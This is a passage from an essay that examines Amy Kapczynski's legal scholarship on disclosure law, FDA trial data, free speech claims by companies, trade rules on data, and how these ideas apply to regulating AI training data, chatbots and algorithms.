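Kapczynski's alternative comes from older Supreme Court cases that lawyers had largely forgotten. In *Corn Products v. Eddy* (1919), the maker of Mary Jane syrup objected to a state law requiring it to list the ingredients on the label. The Court replied that a manufacturer had "no constitutional right to sell goods without giving to the purchaser fair information" about them.

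The companies had a stronger case in *National Fertilizer Association v. Bradley* (1937). South Carolina required fertilizer makers to print their detailed ingredients on the label. The companies had spent millions of dollars on secret formulas, and feared that rivals would copy them and that farmers would mix their own. Nobody suggested that the fertilizer was dangerous, and the companies said that existing labels gave farmers the information they needed. The Court upheld the law anyway, even for fertilizer made before it passed.

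Kapczynski concludes from these cases that a state may require disclosure as a condition of sale whenever the information shows the nature of the product. The state needs a rational reason, but it doesn't have to prove danger or fraud. This rule easily covers cigarette additives. The judges in *Reilly* set *Corn Products* aside because it involved limited disclosure and a concern about fraud, but the fertilizer case, which they did not cite, involved neither.

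The principle is less secure when the information has little to do with what a product contains. Kapczynski's broadest version covers anything about a product or service that is relevant to consumers, including the prices insurers pay for drugs. The old cases don't establish a principle that broad. A court today might also say that *Monsanto* has replaced them, although *Monsanto* cites *Corn Products* with approval.

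Requiring disclosure could also discourage innovation, because companies have less reason to develop a formula that competitors can copy from a label. Kapczynski concedes that governments could require disclosure unwisely and discourage investment, but answers that in a democracy the public has the right to decide. Her answer addresses who should choose, but it doesn't help a legislator work out when publication is worth the lost investment. Her work on drug trials is more useful for that.

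### What the FDA knows about drugs

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first test it on people and send the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency therefore holds the world's largest known collection of clinical data, but researchers can see little of it. In *The Big Data Regulator, Rebooted*, Morten and Kapczynski (2021) want the agency to release the plans for each trial, the summaries written by companies and FDA reviewers, and the data on individual participants.

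The plans matter because they show whether researchers changed what they measured after seeing the results. A published study of the antidepressant Paxil in young people called it effective and generally well tolerated. Independent researchers later obtained the data and found that the drug had failed on every outcome the study was designed to measure, and that the data clearly showed a risk of suicidal behaviour. Doctors had been writing over two million prescriptions a year for children. Almost three and a half years before Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx, the FDA held data with signs that the drug was dangerous to the heart. Outsiders could not examine that data, though they might have missed the signs too.

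Researchers can request such data under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the federal public-records law. They have to identify documents they have never seen, wait months or years, and sometimes pay tens of thousands of dollars. The agency may then withhold trade secrets and "confidential commercial information", a wider category of private business information. It lets companies propose what to black out. Before 2019, companies generally had to show that release would cause substantial competitive harm. That year, the Supreme Court held that it was enough for a company to keep the information private and give it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

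The journalist Charles Seife ran into most of these obstacles. In December 2016 he requested trial records for eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy that the FDA had just approved against the recommendation of its own advisory committee. According to Morten and Kapczynski, its maker, Sarepta, eventually charged close to $1 million per patient per year. Seife sued in 2017 with help from a Yale team that included Kapczynski, but most of the data was still secret in the summer of 2020. A federal judge ruled for the FDA and Sarepta later that year, and an appeals court agreed in 2022. Congress had amended FOIA in 2016 so that agencies could withhold records only if they foresaw harm from releasing them, but the appeals court held that harm to Sarepta's commercial interests was enough.

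That defeat supports the view that researchers can't rely on FOIA, but it doesn't stop the FDA from releasing data voluntarily. FOIA permits agencies to withhold business secrets but doesn't require them to. Morten and Kapczynski argue that the main obstacles are the FDA's own regulations, which it could rewrite, and its mistaken readings of some statutes. Genuine trade secrets are harder to release, because a criminal law forbids officials to disclose them without legal authority.

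For the most sensitive data, researchers would sign contracts that protect participants' privacy and could forbid them to pass secrets to competitors. The FDA could give health researchers priority over rival companies, and it can't attach such conditions under FOIA. These limits answer much of the objection about lost incentives, since a company whose rivals never see its data mainly loses the ability to hide bad results. They also make the plan far more cautious than the fertilizer rule, under which anyone can read the secret on the label.

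European regulators released data on more than 130 drugs under a policy begun in 2015 and suspended in 2018, with no obvious harm to the industry. This is only mildly reassuring, because drugs take many years to develop, so a fall in research might not show up that soon.

The FDA has become more open since 2025, though mostly about its own decisions. That July it published more than 200 letters telling companies why it had not approved their drugs, and in September it promised to publish new ones promptly. It still removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information from the letters. They show the reviewers' concerns, but nobody can use them to reanalyse a trial.

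### Ranking algorithms

Kapczynski applies the fertilizer rule to social media. She writes that Facebook is little but data and algorithms, so an explanation of how it ranks posts is information about the product, and a state could require Facebook to provide one. Politicians often criticise companies over what they promote or remove, and while the ranking rules are secret, the public can't tell whether a company has changed them to please the government.

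But a farmer can't use a fertilizer label to spoil the fertilizer for everyone else, whereas a spammer or foreign propagandist who knows exactly how Facebook ranks posts can write posts that exploit the formula. Lawmakers should therefore be careful about what they make Facebook disclose, but the risk doesn't justify giving the company a constitutional right to secrecy. A state could require Facebook to publish the main factors in its ranking and what the ranking is designed to maximise, and to give researchers the exact details under contracts like those proposed for drug data. Independent researchers would need money and expertise to use those details. Research on platforms has much less of both than medicine, which, as Morten and Kapczynski stress, has plenty after decades of public funding.

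### An AI model's training data

Kapczynski's 2022 article mentions machine learning as one reason that control over data has become more valuable, but it does not discuss the data used to train AI models. Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, when the developer collected the data, and whether the datasets contain personal information or copyrighted material.

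Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general in December 2025 over the state's training data law. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Goodwin's *xAI Challenges California's Training Data* (2026) explains that the company claims forced disclosure would take its trade secrets without compensation. xAI also raised free-speech and vagueness claims. Kapczynski anticipated the takings argument in 2020, when she listed this kind of claim among the ways that information companies could escape democratic control.

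So far the argument has failed. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. The takings claim was too abstract, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports, because xAI needed to show that the information it would have to publish qualified as a trade secret. The company appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. It had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

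Bernal's ruling does not adopt Kapczynski's principle, because a company with more specific evidence might still win. California would win more easily under her approach, because the state never promised xAI secrecy and is asking for information about what went into a product. AB 2013 also covers systems released as far back as 2022, before the state enacted it. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* identifies this as an issue to watch. *National Fertilizer* helps California on this point, because the Court allowed South Carolina's law to cover fertilizer that companies had already made.

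The comparison with ingredients is good but imperfect. California argues that the summaries help people compare systems and see where a model's biases might come from, much as a label helps a buyer. But a list of data sources also resembles a list of suppliers, and xAI says even a partial list could show rivals what to collect. A very detailed list might help people plant false or malicious text where a developer will collect it.

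The summaries that companies have published are too general to pose much of a threat. The Institute for Law & AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both posted theirs, which makes it harder for xAI to argue that compliance would destroy its business. Popular AI describes OpenAI's summary as a set of broad groups, such as public material, data from partners and information from users. xAI's summary is similar, so an illustrator can't use it to find out whether Grok learned from a particular drawing.

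## Free speech, trade rules and the regulation of AI

Kapczynski made her most direct statements about AI before ChatGPT existed, and most of them were sceptical. In 2020 she wrote that machine learning extracted patterns from huge datasets and was "decidedly less than real intelligence", though she granted that it gave companies significant new power. A long footnote listed projects that had disappointed. IBM's Watson was supposed to transform cancer care by learning from real patients, but the records were so poor that its developers relied on synthetic data, and it sometimes gave dangerous advice. Self-driving cars were much further off than companies had predicted, and might never arrive in the promised form.

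She went further in her introduction to the Knight Institute's *Data and Democracy* (2021), an essay series produced with the LPE Project, writing that machine-learning techniques were not "intelligent" in any real sense and that people thought them far more reliable than they were. One program for predicting COVID risk had learned to associate a font with bad outcomes, because hospitals with sicker patients used that font on their charts.

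Part of this is now out of date. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, although nobody can yet buy a car that drives itself everywhere. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, enough for a gold medal. Later models can do much more. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that these systems lack any real intelligence. But Kapczynski was right about Watson, and her warnings about bias and unexplained errors have held up better than her doubts about what AI can do.

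She wrote that training one language model took as much energy as making and running an American car, but the article she cited gives a figure of five cars and concerns carbon emissions, not energy. That figure also came from an automated search for a model design that used an unusual amount of computation, not from an ordinary training run. Her larger point was that the benefits and harms fall on different people, as when one person gets better television recommendations and another lives with the flooding.

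Kapczynski's argument about corporate power can hold even if AI is highly capable, because more capable systems make data and secret methods more valuable, and the laws that protect them more important. More capable AI does weaken her case against Zuboff, which rested partly on doubts that companies could steer people's behaviour. Those doubts do not imply a view on catastrophic risk.

She worried more about unequal access to the technology. Palantir, for example, sells its profiling tools to police and to companies that can afford them, while defendants have no access to them. Writers on the LPE blog have described a similar imbalance in the workplace. Kapczynski cites Brishen Rogers's post *Worker Surveillance and Class Power* (2018) on employers who use digital tools to watch and manipulate workers. In another post, *The House Always Wins* (2023), Veena Dubal argued that ride-hailing companies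 use data to pay drivers different and unpredictable amounts for similar work, which makes the job resemble gambling. In a talk at Harvard's Ash Center, Yochai Benkler applied the LPE framework directly to AI and argued that the industry's data practices favour monopolies and deepen the imbalance between workers and managers.

### How free speech became a business argument

In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours because it interfered with freedom of contract. The Court later gave up that approach, but Kapczynski argues in *The Lochnerized First Amendment and the FDA* (2018) that companies now use the right to free speech to get similar results. She argued more bluntly in *Free Speech, Incorporated*, a 2019 essay for Boston Review, that companies hope to win from conservative courts what they cannot win through democratic politics.

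The strategy works because so much regulation depends on what people say. Furniture oil sold as a cleaning product is not a drug, but if the seller calls it a cure for cancer, the FDA can regulate it as a drug. A company can therefore describe a rule about drugs as a rule about speech.

For a long time that description gave companies only limited protection. Under *Central Hudson* (1980), government could ban misleading advertising, and could restrict truthful advertising if the rule directly served a substantial public interest and went no further than necessary. The Court became more suspicious of commercial regulation in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Drug companies used records of what each doctor prescribed to target their marketing, and Vermont had restricted the sale of those records without the doctor's consent. The Court struck down the law and suggested that judges should more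 closely scrutinize commercial rules that single out particular content or speakers. Justice Breyer objected that ordinary regulation routinely does this, since a rule about drug labels, for example, applies to drug makers and concerns what they write about drugs.

A federal appeals court relied on *Sorrell* a year later in *United States v. Caronia*. Alfred Caronia, a sales representative, had promoted a drug for unapproved uses such as insomnia, although it carried the FDA's most serious safety warning. The court held that the government could still punish false claims but could not prosecute him for the promotion alone. The dissenting judge pointed out that the approval process produces the evidence showing which claims are false. Kapczynski asked why, on the majority's reasoning, a company should need approval before selling any new drug. In *The Curative Power of Law and Political Economy*,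 a post for the LPE blog, she wrote that courts were "freeing" people from rules that had protected them from snake oil.

Courts have not gone that far. Companies have won more freedom to market approved drugs, but the FDA still decides which new drugs may go on sale. In 2019 the federal appeals court in Washington also rejected a free-speech challenge to the FDA's rules on e-cigarettes, a case Kapczynski had identified as an important test.

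The trend may also be older than Kapczynski suggests. Jeremy Kessler's *The Early Years of First Amendment Lochnerism* traces it to a dispute over taxes on peddling. Kessler argues that its critics defend a tradition of economically neutral free-speech law that never existed, and would do better to present themselves as reformers. If Kessler is right, they need to offer judges a new rule.

### Brakes, search results and chatbots

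Kapczynski's proposed rule draws on the legal scholar Robert Post. On this view, the First Amendment protects speech so that people can govern themselves and feel that they do, and it does not cover anything that does not serve that purpose. She notes that courts do not treat the rules of evidence, or lawyers' advice to clients, as protected speech. Professional advice is a weaker example than she implies, because in 2018 the Supreme Court refused to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with less protection.

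Software for antilock brakes is easy to exclude from free speech protection, since it contributes nothing to public opinion. If all code counted as protected speech, Kapczynski points out, Volkswagen could raise a constitutional objection to fixing the diesel cars it had secretly designed to exceed emissions limits. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted its help to unlock a terrorism suspect's iPhone. The FBI dropped the request before the court ruled.

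The best argument for treating code as speech is that some people write it for others to read. A cryptographer who publishes a program is explaining a method, and a government that could forbid this could suppress security research. But courts can accept that argument and still let the government regulate what programs do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court held that code was speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function. That approach would probably allow most rules about brakes, which makes the absurd results Kapczynski fears less likely, though companies can still force the government to justify each safety rule in court.

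Kapczynski concedes that search rankings are a harder case. In 2003 the company Search King accused Google of maliciously demoting its website, and a court sided with Google on the ground that the rankings were protected opinions. Google later funded academic work defending that view. She replies that people use a search engine to find what they are looking for, so Google is not the speaker who needs protection. In *Free Speech Versus the First Amendment*, Balkin (2023) expects courts to favour digital companies when the companies' speech interests conflict with those of their users.

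*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) went partly against Kapczynski. Texas and Florida had restricted how large platforms remove and rank posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority said that a platform expresses itself when it compiles a feed by its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does, and that a state may not interfere merely to improve the balance of views. The Court did not decide whether this applies to a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. Search falls somewhere between these two kinds of feed, since Google responds to what people ask for but also applies its own standards, for instance against spam.

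*Moody* also points to a danger in Kapczynski's test. If Google is not a speaker, it may be unable to object when a governor orders it to bury an opponent's website in its search results. Her test could still block such an order, because voters need those results to govern themselves, but courts would have to base the protection on the rights of the people searching.

Applying the test to chatbots requires inference. An answer about a ballot measure helps a voter decide, so a law against such answers would be censorship even though no human wrote them. Role-play with a lonely teenager has little to do with self-government, and a state could regulate it like other consumer products. Since the same chatbot does both, judges would have to ask which use each law targets.

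*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised this problem. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to the company's chatbots, killed himself in 2024. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway said she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but let most of the lawsuit continue. She allowed product-liability claims about the app's design, as distinct from claims about the ideas the chatbots expressed. Kapczynski's test would require a similar distinction. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

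Tim Wu proposes another test for judges in the Knight Institute's *Beyond First Amendment Lochnerism*. He argues that they should avoid using the First Amendment to settle a continuing political debate in one side's favor, unless the challenged law censors political speech or reflects prejudice against an unpopular speaker. This test would let legislatures set many rules for chatbots without courts having to decide what each answer contributes to democracy. It would help less with laws like those in *Moody*, which directly concerned political speech.

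### Trade rules on data and code

Even if a country's courts reject all these speech claims, trade agreements it has signed may still limit its regulatory options. The World Trade Organization's founding agreements required members to grant 20-year patents and to let companies copyright software. Later agreements added data rules that Google had lobbied for.

The USMCA, which replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) between the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2020, contains three such rules:

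| Subject | What a government may not do | Main exception in the article |
|---|---|---|
| Data flows (19.11) | Stop a covered company from sending data abroad for its business | Measures necessary for a legitimate public purpose, if they do not discriminate and go no further than needed |
| Data location (19.12) | Make a company keep its computers in the country as a condition of doing business | None |
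| Source code (19.16) | Demand source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of sale | Regulators and courts may demand it for a specific investigation or examination, with safeguards against disclosure |

Kapczynski says such rules prevent measures like Canada's requirement that companies store certain sensitive data, such as health records, on local servers, where it is easier to apply Canadian law.

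The source-code rule could matter more for AI. An agency that wanted every foreign developer to submit its code before release would have to argue that a routine review counts as a specific examination. The rule may not cover a model's weights, the numbers set during training, because they are not source code in the usual sense.

Treaties restrain governments less firmly than constitutional rights do. An American company cannot use the USMCA to have an American court strike down an American statute. Companies also lose treaty cases, as the drug maker Eli Lilly did in 2017 when it challenged Canadian patent rulings under NAFTA. In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for similar rules on data and source code in World Trade Organization talks, to leave Congress room to regulate technology companies. That did not alter the USMCA, which has an original term running to 2036 and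 scheduled a joint review for July 2026 to consider an extension. Encasement by treaty is probably most serious for smaller countries, which can't easily risk losing access to the American market.

### Making companies find out

Kapczynski's most useful idea for AI regulation may come from *Dangerous Times* (2018), an article about drugs. Building on work by Rebecca Eisenberg, she defends the FDA on the grounds that it makes companies produce knowledge that markets would not. She offers this as an alternative to two other defences. People often defend the FDA as a protector of patients, but critics reply that dying patients should be free to take their own risks. Others defend it as a certifier of quality, but the legal scholar Richard Epstein replies that private groups could do that job.

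A large drug trial can cost many millions of dollars, and once the results are public, anyone can use them. A patent still gives a company a reason to prove that its drug works, because the company can then profit from every sale. Nobody profits as much from proving that a drug is harmful. The drug's maker has a reason not to investigate, and a competitor that pays for a trial shares the benefit with the others. Merck's scientists worried early on that Vioxx might harm the heart, but the company designed none of its approval studies to measure that risk.

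The FDA keeps a drug off the market until its maker has run good trials, which forces the company to pay for evidence that might count against its own product. FDA staff then review the evidence, which typically runs to hundreds of thousands of pages, and may rerun the analysis or examine individual patients' records. A private rating service would struggle to do this. The Vioxx case also shows the system's limits, because the FDA approved the drug without a trial designed to test for harm to the heart.

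AI developers plausibly face the same lopsided incentives. A company profits from showing that its model writes good code, but gains much less from discovering that the model encourages delusions. Kapczynski was writing about drugs, so this comparison is an inference from her argument. Others have proposed similar institutions, though. Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) called for a federal agency that could keep some algorithms off the market until tests showed they were safe and effective. In the Knight series, Frank Pasquale supported licences for certain algorithmic tools and bans on especially dangerous ones, while Julie Cohen looked to the audits and stress tests used by bank regulators. Aziz Huq and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar doubted that any one agency could handle the regulation alone.

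The comparison has limits. A drug has a fixed composition, and its maker seeks approval to treat a particular disease, so a trial can measure whether patients improve. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and its developer may change it every few weeks. Regulators could more realistically require tests for particular dangers or uses, such as medical advice, than proof of general safety. They would also need to base testing requirements on something better than the seller's claims, because millions of people might consult a chatbot about their illnesses even if its maker never advertised it for that purpose.

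### Public money and public control

If courts make private companies too hard to regulate, Kapczynski would have the public do more of the work itself. Her 2018 article on free speech proposed much more public funding for health research. A 2023 Vanderbilt University policy brief recommends a similar approach for AI, including public cloud computing and public data resources.

Public money does not guarantee public control. In her interview with The Syllabus, Kapczynski noted that governments had paid for much of the science behind the COVID vaccines but had not required companies to help manufacturers in poorer countries, which the companies refused to do. She also criticised "productivism", the economist Dani Rodrik's name for a policy of public investment in production. In her view, it focuses too much on manufacturing, though far more Americans work in services, and it neglects care.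 She and Joel Michaels examined how agencies should run such programmes in *Administering a Democratic Industrial Policy* (2024).

The vaccine example suggests that governments should set conditions before they subsidise AI data centres or research, because they have the most leverage before they hand over the money. They could ask for computing time for public researchers or access to the results.

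Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Daniel Susser go much further in an essay in the Knight series. They suggest that AI might give planners the information about people's needs that Hayek thought only markets could gather, though they would not necessarily abolish markets. But the plan would require collecting very detailed data about everyone, and it is not obvious that people should trust a government with that data more than they trust Google.

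### Would ordinary law be enough?

State lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein 2026). One objection to so many new rules is that they protect the companies they are meant to restrain, because start-ups, unlike Google, can't afford compliance lawyers. The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* argues that fears of a data monopoly could lead to overregulation, since developers can buy training data or use open collections.

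Others think general law is enough. Judge Frank Easterbrook made the classic version of this argument about the internet in 1996, comparing internet law to a "law of the horse". People sell horses and are injured by them, but the ordinary rules of contract and negligence cover both. Fraud law likewise applies when the swindler uses a chatbot, and *Garcia* survived the company's motion to dismiss without a special AI statute.

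Scholars close to LPE answer the first objection by proposing rules aimed at the largest companies. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) favour tools from antimonopoly law, including the rules that govern utilities. For example, a cloud provider might have to serve all AI developers on equal terms or stay out of building models. Such rules would help new companies, and they address chips and computing power, which remain scarce even if data is plentiful. But they don't solve the problem with licensing. An FDA for AI would favour companies that can afford the tests, unless it exempted small developers or the public paid for some of the testing.

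The reply to Easterbrook follows from Kapczynski's account of how companies gained control of data. They did it largely through contract and trade secret law, so relying on ordinary law means keeping many of the rules that made them powerful. Ordinary lawsuits also usually come after the harm, and they require victims who know what happened to them. Garcia knew which company to sue, but a driver whose pay has been reduced by an algorithm may never find out. Required testing and disclosure would help most in cases like the driver's.
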